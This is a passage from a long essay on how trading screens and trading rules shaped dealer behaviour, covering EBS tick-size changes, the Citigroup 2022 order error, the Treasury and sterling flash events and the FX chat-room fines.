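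EBS kept the fixed buttons and dealt with part of the problem through a trading rule. A click sends an order at the price on the button at that moment, and the order expires if that price has gone by the time it arrives. A dealer who would rather be sure of trading can allow "slippage", a slightly worse price. With slippage of 1.5 pips, he might pay up to 1,500 francs more on 10 million dollars. A "turbo" setting for very fast markets multiplies the allowance. The rule helps when the price changes after the click, but if the number on the button changes just before the click, EBS sends the order at a price he has not had time to read.

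### A fifth decimal place

In March 2011 EBS began to accept prices in tenths of a pip for its five most important currency pairs. Before the change, a dealer who wanted to improve on a bid of 1.3994 dollars per euro had to bid 1.3995, but now he could bid 1.39941. EBS hoped to attract high-frequency traders, firms whose computers place and cancel orders in fractions of a second. Smaller competitors already had the finer prices.

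Human dealers made little use of the new fifth decimal. Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay (2016), in *Human vs. High Frequency Traders in the Interbank FX Market*, cite an earlier study of EBS records in which about 80 percent of human traders used it in less than 20 percent of their orders. Dealers had worked with four decimals for years, and they had less reason to care about the fifth because one step in it was worth only $10 on an order of 1 million euros, compared with $100 for the fourth.

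This habit made them easy to recognize. A large order at a price ending in zero probably came from a person, and a person was less likely than a computer to cancel it. Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay explain how a fast trader could take advantage of this:

1. A dealer bids for 9 million euros at 1.39940.
2. A computer bids for 2 million at 1.39941. The next seller gets a slightly better price from the computer and so sells to it first.
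3. The computer offers its euros at 1.39945. If somebody buys them, it has made 2,000,000 × 0.00004 = $80.
4. If the market starts to fall instead, the computer sells to the dealer at 1.39940 and loses only 2,000,000 × 0.00001 = $20.

If prices had moved in steps of a whole pip, the computer would have had to bid 1.3995 and risk $200. The finer step let it use the dealer's order to limit its loss to a smaller amount. This hurt the dealer, who was more likely to get his euros when the price was about to fall.

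The last digits of the prices suggest that this happened often. At the best bid, 28 percent of prices ended in 0, 18 percent in 1, and progressively fewer in the higher digits, down to 2.5 percent in 9. At the best ask the pattern was reversed, with 19.5 percent ending in 9 and 2.7 percent in 1. One would expect this pattern if computers were bidding just above round numbers and offering just below them. Under whole-pip pricing, all ten last digits had been about equally common.

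The top of the book changed a great deal for euros against dollars:

| | Steps of one pip | Steps of a tenth of a pip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average spread | 1.5 pips | 1.3 pips |
| Share of best bids for only 1 million | 16% | 61% |
| Share of best bids for more than 10 million | 11% | 0.7% |
| Amount needed to move the price by a pip | 15–20 million | 10–15 million |
| Share of trades between two humans | About 15% | About 10% |

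Some of this is arithmetic. If ten dealers' orders used to share one price and now spread over ten, the amount at the best price shrinks even though nobody has withdrawn an order. The fourth row is more informative because it includes all orders within a pip of the best price, and that total fell too.

To check whether the narrower spread was part of a general trend, the two economists compared euro-dollar with three currency pairs whose price step did not change at the time. The euro-dollar spread fell by 0.07 to 0.32 pips relative to those pairs. The comparison is imperfect because those pairs traded mainly on Reuters. The economists report no such comparison for the amounts on offer, so other events in 2011 may have contributed to the drop in those amounts.

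Chaboud and colleagues (2019), in *What Makes HFTs Tick?*, studied the same change and its partial reversal, but the main effect they found was that fast traders became much more willing to trade immediately at other people's prices. With a finer price step, the price changes more often, and each change carries a little information that only a computer can use in time. The fast traders often profited at the expense of slower ones.

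The two studies disagree about whether trading became harder. The CAIA Association's *Tick Size and High-Frequency Trading* reports that Chaboud and colleagues, in the 2019 version of their study, found no substantial change in how easily people could trade. Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay, however, found that much less was available to trade near the best price. Both studies suggest that fast traders gained an advantage over slow ones. Mahmoodzadeh adds in a thesis that manual traders lost their place at the top of the order book and waited longer for their trades.

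The computer in the example made money because of the trading rule, not the display. EBS accepted a bid of 1.39941, and the computer would have made money even if no dealer's screen had shown the fifth digit. The frequent small price changes are harder to attribute to one or the other, since the rule produced them but the dealer had to cope with them on his screen.

EBS moved back to half-pip steps for most of these pairs in September 2012, so that the fifth digit could only be 0 or 5. According to Euromoney's *EBS still a work in progress, says CEO Mandelzis*, EBS said afterwards that there were more orders at each price, that much more was available near the best price, and that prices at the top of the book flashed less. More orders at each price were to be expected, since each pip now had two possible prices instead of ten. EBS had also introduced other trading rules around then to make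 certain predatory strategies unprofitable, which could have produced the same improvements.

Mahmoodzadeh and Gençay found that the average euro-dollar spread had dropped to 1.0 pip by early 2013. This time they had no unaffected currency pairs to compare with euro-dollar, because EBS had changed all the pairs at once. The half-pip step may well have helped narrow the spread, but these figures don't show by how much.

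The current workstation would allow a cleaner test, because a dealer can choose to see prices rounded to the whole pip. Rounding hides the last digits but leaves the trading rules unchanged. If dealers' speed or the quality of their trades changed after they switched the setting, the display would be the likely cause. But dealers choose the setting themselves, so a researcher would do better to assign it at random.

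### Learning a name after the trade

Electronic brokers hide dealers' names before a trade but can reveal them afterwards. On EBS, a dealer sees a code for the other party once his order has gone through. He can't use it to choose whom to trade with, but it may influence what he does next.

Menkhoff and Schmeling (2010), in *Trader see, trader do*, studied this on a Moscow exchange where 722 traders dealt in dollars against roubles. An earlier version, *Learning from post-trade identity disclosure in electronic trading* (2008), gives the details. The exchange had developed its system with Reuters, and the screen showed the best bid and ask with their amounts, the size of the last trade, and running totals of trading on each side. After each trade, the system sent a message to the two parties alone, telling each who the other was.

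The economists had records of 14,109 orders that led to immediate trades in nine one-hour sessions in March 2002, with each trader identified by a code. They treated the traders who dealt the most as the best informed, since a bank with many customers learns from what those customers buy and sell. They then tested whether a trader's next move depended on whom he had just dealt with, leaving out trades that followed within ten seconds because he might not yet have read the counterparty's name.

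Traders usually kept going in the same direction, so that someone who had just bought dollars tended to buy more. The strength of this tendency was 0.257 when the other party had been the smallest trader in the market, on a scale where 1 would mean that a larger than usual trade led to an equally large one. When the other party had been the largest trader, it fell to

0.257 − 0.173 = 0.084,

and after about three more trades it had turned negative. In other words, someone who bought dollars from a very large trader soon tended to sell dollars too. The smallest traders reacted most strongly to whom they had met, and the largest paid more attention to the flow of trades in the market as a whole.

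Menkhoff and Schmeling controlled for recent price changes and market-wide trading, which makes it less likely that both parties were responding to the same news. But every trader in their study received names under the same rule, so they could compare the effects of different names but not a market that revealed names with one that did not.

Friederich and Payne made such a comparison for shares in *Trading anonymity and order anticipation*. They measured what happened when a stock market stopped telling the parties to a trade each other's names. Trading became much easier and cheaper, especially in shares where a few brokers did most of the business. They think people had used the names to predict how much more a large trader was likely to buy or sell, so they could trade first.

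This fits the Moscow results surprisingly well. Large traders there often split a big order into many ordinary-sized ones to avoid attention. A small trader who learned from the name that a large one had just sold to him could guess that more sales were coming and sell as well, at the large trader's expense. Currency dealers might not respond just as stockbrokers did, so it would be risky to conclude that EBS should hide names altogether.

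### Publishing the prices of bond trades

Until 2002, someone who wanted to buy an American company's bond usually had to ask dealers for prices by telephone and could do little to check them. Unlike the dealer, the customer did not know what others had recently paid. From July 2002, the dealers' self-regulatory body in the United States required them to report their corporate bond trades and began to publish the prices, starting with large issues by financially strong companies.

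Customers still bought from dealers in the same way, so the change was mainly in what people could see. Customers could now look up a recent price and complain if a dealer's price was much worse.

Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman (2006), in *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds*, estimated what institutions paid dealers to trade before and after trades in some bonds became public. Trading costs fell by about 50 percent for those bonds and by about 20 percent for bonds whose trades did not become public.

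How much of this was due to publication depends on why costs also fell for the bonds whose prices weren't published. Suppose trading either kind of bond cost 100 at first, and afterwards cost 50 for bonds with published prices and 80 for the others. If costs were falling everywhere for some unrelated reason, publication cut the cost for the first group from 80 to 50, or 37.5 percent, which is still a large effect. The three economists favor another explanation, that customers used the published prices to judge similar bonds that had none. In that case, publication also caused some or all of the 20 percent fall.

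Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) came closer to an experiment in *Transparency and Liquidity*. When the authorities began publishing trades for a selected group of bonds with middling credit ratings, the researchers compared them with similar bonds whose trades stayed private. Spreads on the first group narrowed relative to the second, except on very large trades. Bonds that rarely traded showed no effect, perhaps because a price from several weeks ago does little to help a customer negotiate.

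### Making one number stand out

In all of these cases, people gained or lost information. A display can also change what they notice without changing the information, for example by putting a number in larger type or next to the button they are about to press. Psychologists call an item's tendency to attract attention its salience.

Much of the research on salience in trading concerns what an investor paid for a share. Many investors sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep those that have fallen, a pattern economists call the disposition effect. Apart from taxes, the purchase price should matter little in this decision, which should depend on how the share price will move in future.

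*Debiasing the Disposition Effect by Reducing the Saliency of Information about a Stock's Purchase Price* (Frydman and Rangel, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which people traded shares on screens that showed the purchase price more or less prominently. The disposition effect was about 25 percent smaller when the price was less prominent.

In *The Impact of Salience on Investor Behavior* (2020), Frydman and Wang studied accounts at a Chinese brokerage that had changed its display to make the purchase price more prominent. Customers could already get this information before the change. The disposition effect grew by 17 percent relative to that of investors not exposed to the new display. This was not a controlled experiment, but people were trading with their own money, and the effect was in the same direction as the laboratory result.

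The first study used laboratory volunteers and the second used private investors, so neither tested professional dealers. A currency dealer who makes hundreds of decisions a day, and whose bank limits how much he can lose, may have learned to ignore what he paid. But he also sees his position and running profit all day, and his bonus depends on them. The dealer in Zurich whom colleagues admired for holding a position long after others had given up could have been showing good judgment if he was winning, or the disposition effect if he was losing.

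Banks could test this cheaply by moving the profit figure to a second screen for some dealers and comparing their trades with those of colleagues who still see it next to the prices. They could test smaller details the same way, such as the smiley face that the EBS workstation puts on an order filled at a better price than the dealer asked for. CME Group lists no matching symbol for an order filled at a worse price, so dealers reviewing their trades have to find those themselves.

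## What have dealers missed because of their screens?

Regulators and exchanges have investigated a few trading accidents closely enough to reconstruct what people could see at the time. In two of them, a trader sent orders by mistake. In two others, prices that dealers relied on vanished within seconds. It is fairer to judge the display by whether the same people, with the same limits and colleagues, would have avoided the trouble with a better one, because displays are easy to blame once everyone knows which warning mattered.

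### A key that went on selling

In July 1998 a trader sold thousands of French government bond futures on Matif, the futures exchange in Paris. Investigators traced the sales to a key that the trader had pressed repeatedly by accident. At Perkins Silver, a slip of the finger usually produced only one wrong trade and a cry of disgust.

On an anonymous market, a trader who is selling without realizing it sees the bids shrink and the price fall, much as if someone else were selling. A position display would show that the sales were the trader's own, but only after the first contracts had been sold, and only if the trader looked at it.

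I doubt a better display would have helped much, because the fault lay mainly in how easily the keyboard sent orders and in the lack of a limit on their total. Each order could be ordinary in size, so a check on single orders might have found nothing wrong. A limit on how many contracts one person could sell in a minute would have stopped the selling, and so would a rule that traders confirm each order with a different key.

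### Fifty-eight million units

The Citigroup mistake of 2 May 2022 is much better documented, because two British regulators fined the firm and published their reasons. They are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how markets work, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) match on nearly every detail. Citigroup settled with both regulators, so it did not contest the findings at a hearing. The desk traded shares, not currencies or bonds, but its order system gave warnings much like those on the EBS form. Traders could override some of them ("soft blocks") but not others ("hard blocks").

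That morning, a bank holiday in London, a client asked to sell futures on an index of shares from around the world. A trader set out to hedge part of the bank's resulting exposure by selling European shares worth 58 million dollars. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to

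58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion.

The regulators give a slightly lower figure, 444 billion dollars, for the 349 share orders that the system created.

The trader checked the size in a box that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the outside source of that price was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead, and the box showed −58,000,000 (58,000,000 × −1). The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. The minus sign may have looked right, since this was a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

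| Display | What it showed | What it left out | What the trader did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value box | −58,000,000 | The real index price | Clicked "Execute" |
| Warning window | The first 18 of 711 warnings | The other 693, unless the trader scrolled down | Overrode the soft blocks |
| Final confirmation | 291 orders worth about 196 billion dollars | Any comparison with the 58 million intended | Clicked "OK" |
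| Risk system, 11 minutes later | A short position of 800 million dollars, growing fast | The order that had caused it | Went back and found the mistake |

The warning window mixed hard and soft blocks in one list. To read all of it, the trader would have had to scroll through 40 screens of up to 18 lines each. The only warning about the order's total value was at the bottom, and it gave no figure, only a notice that the system could not find the total because market data were missing. The trader could either cancel everything or override the soft blocks without scrolling down first.

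The hard blocks stopped 58 of the orders, worth 248 billion dollars, because each was for more than 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares. The rest went to the final confirmation.

This confirmation suggests that the display was only partly to blame. It showed the total in a small table, without hundreds of other lines around it, and the total was more than three thousand times what the trader had intended. But the trader had already checked the size once and found the expected number, and someone who believes an order is correct may treat the final confirmation as a formality.

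Earlier incidents suggest that people on the desk were used to closing such windows. In November 2020 a trader there dismissed a warning that a price limit would apply to some orders. The limit came from a software change that nobody had told the desk about. The trader realized something was wrong only when the orders took unusually long to go through, and explained that traders often got that warning because of problems with market data and price limits. According to the PRA, the firm's internal auditors had found three months earlier that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in this system.

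### Looking for the reason in the news

The orders next went to a program that divides large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. Other dealers could see only the pieces. The program received 284 orders, worth 189 billion dollars, and automatic controls suspended 242 of them. By the time the trader cancelled the rest at 09:10, after about 14 minutes, Citigroup had sold shares worth 1.4 billion dollars. An index of European shares outside the UK had meanwhile fallen to just over 4 percent below its previous close, and Citigroup lost 48 million dollars.

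The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. Six minutes before the mistake, it had handed over to a desk that usually looked after outside clients' orders. This desk's monitoring screen received 284 alerts, each for an order of more than 25 million dollars, and anyone who examined them could see that they all came from one trader. The alerts partly explained why the market was falling, but the people covering the desk were calling colleagues and checking newswires to find an explanation for clients.

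A second team watched for signs of a disorderly market, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The trader expected the risk system to show a long position of 1.075 billion dollars, but it correctly showed a short one. The wrong number in the value box had matched what the trader expected.

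The display contributed to the mistake. An empty value box would have been safer than one showing −58,000,000, and the FCA calls the warning window "poorly designed". The trader would probably have noticed if the box had shown 444 billion dollars, but this isn't certain, because the same trader then clicked "OK" under a figure of 196 billion.

Both regulators put more weight on a missing limit. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of an order, although the equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at 4 billion dollars in 2022. The same block in London would have stopped the whole order, however carelessly anyone read the screen. Another hard block, which compared each order with the stock's usual daily trading, would also have cancelled everything, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the program. Within two weeks Citigroup had introduced both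 in London.

The selling went on longer because the monitoring team was short of people, with one job vacant for a year. A control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move might also have limited the damage, but Citigroup had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed the change.

An earlier and smaller case from the same PRA notice is better evidence against a display. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank to Citigroup, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The staff who handled rejections saw the purchase first, split it in two, and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until after the closing auction. The purchase pushed up the share price, which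 fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost 2.7 million dollars.

The monitoring system in that case neither linked the two orders nor ranked rejections by size, so the staff reviewed the rejections one by one. If the sale had appeared next to the purchase, they would very likely have understood what was happening. The trader could also have warned them about the paired orders but didn't.

### How often do dealers slip?

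Official inquiries concentrate on spectacular failures, so we learn little from them about everyday ones. Leaver and Reader (2016), in *Human Factors in Financial Trading*, studied incidents that a trading organization had recorded in its normal business. They developed categories for the human problems behind such incidents, then tested them by having experts classify 20 incidents and comparing the answers with a reference classification. The experts agreed well enough for Leaver and Reader to apply the categories to 750 incidents, about 1 percent of trades.

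Slips and lapses, such as typing a wrong figure or forgetting a step, played a part in 61 percent of the incidents. Problems with situation awareness, meaning that people did not notice or understand what was going on, played a part in 51 percent, and teamwork problems in 40 percent. Some incidents involved more than one of these. In the most serious incidents, problems with situation awareness and teamwork were the most common.

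Citigroup's mistake would fit all of these categories. The trader entered a number in the wrong field and misunderstood the size of the order, and the colleagues covering the monitoring desk did not connect their alerts with the falling market.

The 51 percent comes closest of these figures to measuring inattention, but it is not the share of incidents that screens caused. A trader can lose track of the market because a display hides something, because he is tired, or because a colleague forgot to mention a trade. Slips are just as ambiguous, since a trader can enter the same wrong number because the form is confusing or because he is careless.

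### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and fell most of the way back within twelve minutes, with no news to explain it. The yield on the ten-year note, which falls when the price rises, dropped from 2.02 percent at 9:33 to 1.86 percent at 9:39 and was back at 1.99 percent before 9:45. As far as investigators could tell, nobody had typed a wrong number. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), written with four other US agencies, reconstructs those minutes from the trading platforms' records, which identify the firm behind each order.

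Traders were already nervous. At 8:30 the government had published slightly weak retail sales figures. Going by the previous two years, a surprise of that size should have lowered the ten-year yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but it fell by 0.11 within 25 minutes. Over the next hour the order books thinned. Between 9:30 and 9:45, the depth in the ten-year note was about 20 percent of its average for that time of day.

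Most of the orders came from the banks' dealers and from principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, almost entirely by computer, and by then did more than half the trading. To protect themselves, the trading firms quoted much smaller amounts but kept their bids and offers close together. The banks' dealers moved theirs further apart, and at times they offered hardly any ten-year notes, or none, on the main electronic platform.

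A dealer who watched only the best bid and ask could easily have missed how thin the market had become. In the futures market, the average gap between the best bid and ask that day was only about a seventh wider than on quiet days. Trading never stopped, and volume during those twelve minutes was six to ten times higher than usual. Yet someone who wanted to trade $100 million of ten-year notes at once, a large but not unusual amount, would have had to accept prices far from the best one displayed.

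Dealers also could not tell from the volume how many different firms were buying. While the price was rising, 14.9 percent of the trading in ten-year notes was firms trading with themselves, probably because two of a firm's programs had traded with each other. These trades counted toward the volume even though the notes did not change owners, and they accounted for almost a fifth of the excess of buying over selling. Dealers who took heavy buying as a sign that many others expected a rise were partly misled.

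Futures screens also left out 50 to 90 percent of the orders in the book, because they showed only the ten best prices on each side. At about 9:39, the price of the 30-year bond future was still rising and came close enough to some large sell orders for them to appear on the screen. At that moment the price turned around. Most of those orders never traded, because the price did not reach them.

The joint report says only that the two events coincided. Buyers may have lost their nerve because they saw the sellers, which would fit what traders at Perkins Silver did when a large amount suddenly appeared. It is also unclear whether a longer list of prices would have prevented the jump. In the market for the bonds themselves, the most detailed data services carried the entire order book, and prices rose just as sharply. This is only a rough comparison, since computers kept the two markets within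 a few thousandths of a second of each other.

Even the visible futures orders became slightly less dependable as the exchange's computers slowed down. A few firms that traded very little that day cancelled a huge number of orders that were too far from the current price to appear in the ten visible levels. At one point around 40 messages arrived in one millisecond. New orders had to wait, so a trader who clicked on a displayed price was more likely to find it gone.

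Some firms switched off their automatic pricing and went back to trading by hand or by voice. This was sensible for them, but it left fewer orders for everyone else.

The agencies found no single cause. No order was unusually large, and no group of firms changed its position enough during the twelve minutes to explain the jump. At the start, two orders were for 3,000 and 2,100 ten-year futures, worth 300 million and 210 million dollars at face value. Orders of this size were common on other days, but this time other firms did not fully replace the offers the two orders had used up. The shortage of offers was real. Better displays would have shown it to dealers sooner, but a dealer who saw it clearly might have withdrawn his own offers faster.

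### Why displayed depth disappears

Traders can usually cancel the orders they post on the screen, so the displayed depth is what a dealer could trade if nobody reacted to him. This hardly matters for a small trade, but when the trade is large or the market is nervous, other people's reactions can determine the price he gets.

In an invented example, a dealer wants to sell 20 million pounds for dollars, and his screen shows four bids for 5 million each. He sells the first 5 million. The other three bidders, one person and two computers, have been watching the same price. When it falls, they cancel and bid lower, in case someone has information that they don't.

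| Amount | Bid before he starts | What he gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 5 million pounds | 1.2600 | 1.2600 |
| Second 5 million | 1.2599 | 1.2580 |
| Third 5 million | 1.2598 | 1.2560 |
| Fourth 5 million | 1.2597 | 1.2540 |
| Total in dollars | 25,197,000 | 25,140,000 |

He receives 57,000 dollars less than his screen suggested, although every bid on it was genuine when he looked. The bidders acted reasonably, but each cancellation shows the others a thinner market and gives them more reason to cancel. As with dealers who all act on the same headline, several people react to one signal and their reactions look like new information.

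A dealer also has to consider whether he can resell the pounds he buys. In normal times he can sell them to another dealer within seconds, so he can bid for a large amount. If he thinks other dealers are about to stop buying, it is safer to bid for less or not at all, because he may have to hold the pounds while the price falls.

### Midnight in London

Something like this happened to the pound on 7 October 2016, on a far larger scale. In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) used data from the Reuters electronic broker, which handled between 5 and 10 percent of spot trading between pounds and dollars. Shortly after midnight in London, the pound fell by nearly 10 percent against the dollar in about 40 seconds. It recovered most of the loss within ten minutes.

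A minute before the fall, dealers on that system could see about 60 million pounds of orders at the ten prices closest to the best bid and ask. An official inquiry quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound* found that people traded around 252 million pounds there in the eight seconds from 00:07:03, mostly because someone wanted to sell. So dealers could at first trade more than the screen showed, because others kept adding bids or had bids that it didn't display. The pound fell less than 1 percent during those seconds, from 1.2600 to 1.2494 dollars.

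The gap between the best bid and ask barely changed until about 00:07:14, and by 00:07:17 there were almost no orders to buy pounds. A dealer who relied on that gap for warning had about three seconds. If he had watched the amounts on order, he might have noticed sell orders outgrowing buy orders from about 00:07:00. That would have given him about 17 seconds, which was long enough to cancel a bid but probably not to find out what was happening.

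Noss and colleagues also estimated, from how the exchange rate had responded to past orders, that the selling alone should have moved the price by between 1.03 and 2.87 percent. A large sale could therefore explain the pound's 1.8 percent fall in the first 15 seconds, but the rest of the fall was far too big for selling alone to explain. The missing bids are the obvious candidate for the rest, though the researchers say it is hard to know how much weight each possible explanation deserves.

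A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, conducted the inquiry. The BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) identified several causes. The time of day mattered a great deal. Asian trading had only just begun, and some of the staff on duty had lower risk limits than London's daytime dealers and knew less about which trading programs suited such conditions. Automatic stop-loss sales and sales by firms that had to protect their options positions added to the pressure. The committee found no firm evidence of a mistyped order, but could not rule one out.

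One cause did involve what was on people's screens. The futures exchange automatically paused trading in sterling futures, as its rules required after a sharp move. The pause was meant to give futures traders time to think, but some dealers and programs used the futures price as a guide when setting their own prices in the spot market, and they withdrew when it stopped. A speech published by the BIS describes both human and automated traders as withdrawing in response to the unexpected movement.

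Other records show how far the banks pulled back. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) examines about 30,000 trades in currency derivatives between pounds and dollars, nearly all of them agreements to exchange the two currencies at a later date. Dealers usually traded about 32 million pounds a second but only 0.2 million during the crash, according to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018). The cost of buying and selling again rose to about 60 times its normal level. Trading between dealers fell from 61 percent of the market to 2 percent.

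This last figure supports the idea that dealers withdrew because they could not pass their positions on. With so few other dealers to trade with, they could hedge only 31 percent of what they bought from and sold to clients. Schroeder and colleagues also found that dealers were better informed than their clients during the crash, which counts against the suspicion that they withdrew because clients knew more than they did.

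The same study found that problems in the spot and derivatives markets made each other worse. Derivatives dealers set their prices by looking at the spot market, so when the spot price became unreliable, they quoted worse prices or none. Spot dealers could then no longer hedge easily in derivatives, which gave them another reason to hold back. The FCA estimates that this made trading conditions in the spot market 12 percent worse. The estimate depends on a statistical model of 21 chaotic minutes, so I trust the direction of the effect more than the exact number.

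A better display probably would not have kept the pound from falling. The screens on the Reuters system showed the bids disappearing in roughly real time, and the dealers who reacted were reading them correctly. More experienced staff with higher limits might have kept bidding, and so might dealers at a busier hour. The time of day, staffing and the structure of the market explain more of the fall than the screens do.

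After the sterling flash crash, dealers could not agree how far the pound had fallen. Thomson Reuters told Markets Media that the lowest confirmed trade on its system was at $1.1491. Risk.net's *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion* reported that some trades were as low as $1.13 and that a group of banks wanted to set the official low at $1.18.

A great deal of money could depend on which number the banks used. Suppose a customer had told his bank to sell 10 million pounds if the rate fell to 1.16. With an official low of 1.18, he would have kept his pounds. With a low of 1.1491, the bank might have sold them for him at 1.15, shortly before the rate recovered to 1.24, as The Independent reported. The difference to him would have been

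10,000,000 × (1.24 − 1.15) = 900,000 dollars.

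## Is the market really on the screen?

The banks' dispute over the pound's lowest price on the night it crashed is awkward for the strongest version of Knorr Cetina's idea, because they would have had little to argue about if their dealers had all seen the same market. That version combines two claims. The first is that the market exists only on the screens. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger write that it has "no existence independent from the informational presentation of the market on screen". The second is that the screens are the same on every trading floor.

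Whether dealers see the same prices on screen is separate from whether they trade there, so an objection to one claim may not apply to the other. In the mid-1970s, banks around the world could read the same page of prices on Monitor, but they had to trade by telephone or telex. On EBS today, dealers trade inside the system, but two of them can see different best prices because their banks have different credit agreements.

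### Rival dealers in private chat rooms

Relationships could still be worth a lot of money a decade after the Zurich fieldwork, although Knorr Cetina had argued that they no longer held the currency market together. Between 2008 and 2013, dealers at competing banks formed small groups in online chat rooms and told one another what their clients were about to buy and sell. According to the FCA, they used code names for the clients and called their groups names such as "the players" and "1 team, 1 dream". One participant wrote "we all die together" in a chat room that the FCA describes in its case against Barclays.

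The dealers wanted this information partly because of the "fix", a benchmark exchange rate that companies and funds use to value what they own. A client can ask a bank to trade at the fix, whatever it turns out to be. The 4 p.m. fix came from trading on one electronic broker between 30 seconds before the hour and 30 seconds after it.

Suppose that clients of Banks A, B and C want to buy 200, 150 and 120 million euros at the fix, and that clients of Bank D want to sell 70 million. The dealer at Bank A has promised his clients 200 million euros and must buy them somewhere. His own screens show him that order and the public price. If the four dealers compare notes, he also knows that their clients together want to buy

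200 + 150 + 120 − 70 = 400 million euros,

so the rate will probably rise before four o'clock. He buys early at an average of 1.3976 dollars. If the fix comes out at 1.3984, he has made 200,000,000 × 0.0008 = 160,000 dollars at his clients' expense. Had Bank D's clients been selling 600 million, the four banks together would have been sellers, and buying early would have been a mistake. The public price at a quarter to four could have been identical in both cases.

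The FCA accepts that a bank may trade to protect itself against the risk from its clients' orders, and may profit from doing so. It objected to dealers sharing confidential information and trying to move the rate, sometimes together with dealers at other banks. Dealers also tried to push prices far enough to trigger clients' stop-loss orders. An American regulator found that dealers had disclosed their own positions and changed them to suit the group, as the BBC reported in *Six banks fined £2.6bn by regulators over forex failings*.

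In November 2014 the FCA fined Citibank, HSBC, JPMorgan, Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS a total of 1.1 billion pounds for failing to control their dealers. American and Swiss authorities also imposed penalties, including one on Bank of America, as Euromoney's *$4.2 billion FX fines are just the beginning* reported. In 2015 the FCA fined Barclays 284 million pounds.

Knorr Cetina has a good reply to this objection. Typed conversations were always part of her scopic system, and she and Bruegger even argue that talk helps keep the market going. It fills the gaps between trades and gives dealers the background for what they do on the electronic broker. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger call this "social liquidity". A few groups of friends could not have held together a market that turned over $5.3 trillion a day. The groups also depended on the shared display, since they needed a public price to trade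 at and the fix came from an electronic broker.

This reply still places the market on the screen but drops the claim that everyone sees the same one. A chat room with four members appears on screens but carries information only to those four people, so in Knorr Cetina's own terms it is a pipe. Its members could use what they learned there to try to change the price everyone else saw. A dealer outside the group would see the euro rising and might think people were buying in response to news.

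The chat rooms also suggest that dealers policed themselves less well than the Zurich study implies. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger describe a market beyond the reach of national and international law, in which dealers set and enforced their own rules of conduct. The dealers in the chat rooms enforced loyalty to one another against their clients. It is hard to say how common this was, because the FCA took action against the banks where it had found the worst misconduct.

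The Zurich study probably could not have detected such groups, if any existed in the 1990s. Dealers chose which of their typed records to release, and few people would hand over evidence against themselves. Duterme, who has done fieldwork in finance, lists "the inadmissible" among the things that interviews cannot bring out, and argues for watching professionals at work instead. Bruegger did watch for a year, but from inside one bank, so he would have seen only one end of a conversation with a rival.

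### What a trading room adds

Daniel Beunza and David Stark made sixty half-day visits to the Wall Street trading room of an international bank, which they call International Securities in *Tools of the Trade*. They had expected to find instantaneous global information, and they found plenty, but the bank's competitors had the same information. The two sociologists concluded that the traders made their money by interpreting it differently, with help from people sitting nearby.

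These traders practiced a more elaborate form of arbitrage than buying dollars in Zurich to sell them in London. They looked for two securities whose prices ought to be related and bet on the relationship. Each desk looked for a different relationship. The merger desk, for instance, traded shares of companies that had announced they would merge.

Suppose one company has offered 0.8 of its own shares for each share in another. The buyer's shares stand at 50 dollars and the target's at 36. If the merger goes through, each target share will be worth 0.8 × 50 = 40 dollars. The merger desk's formula turns the gap between 36 and 40 into the probability that it will:

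36 / (0.8 × 50) = 90 percent.

A trader who thinks the merger is more likely than that buys the target's shares and sells the buyer's. But the formula is crude because it assumes the target's shares would be worthless if the merger failed. If they would fall to 30 dollars instead, the same prices imply a probability of only 60 percent, since 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 36. Two traders who see the same prices can therefore disagree about whether the target's shares are worth buying.

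At International Securities, Beunza and Stark write, "no two screens are the same", and even traders two desks apart looked at almost entirely different things. A junior trader who carried out clients' orders had programmed cells on his screen to turn cyan when prices met a client's conditions and dark green when they did not. He also kept a window he called his magnifying glass, which showed sixty shares, each representing a sector such as oil or microchips. His colleague two desks away traded convertible bonds, which the holder can exchange for shares, and used software that estimated the value of that right.

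The traders also learned things from the room that their screens couldn't show. In January 2001, Investors Group offered to buy MacKenzie Financial and let its shareholders choose between cash and shares. The cash was worth more, but one desk thought MacKenzie's directors and senior managers would take the shares because selling out would look bad. The desk planned to borrow the managers' stock, choose the cash, and later return the borrowed stock.

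The plan worked only if most other shareholders chose cash too. Investors Group had set aside a limited amount of cash, and if too many people asked for it, everyone would receive part of their payment in shares, which the traders needed to repay their lenders. If few people asked for cash, the traders would have to buy the shares they owed at a very high price.

A Bloomberg terminal listed the twenty largest shareholders but didn't show what they would do. The traders could guess what a big fund manager like Fidelity would do. Hedge funds were harder to predict, so the head of the desk shouted "Cash or stock?" to the merger traders opposite, who were working on the same deal. They were taking cash, so he concluded, correctly, that hedge funds elsewhere would do the same.

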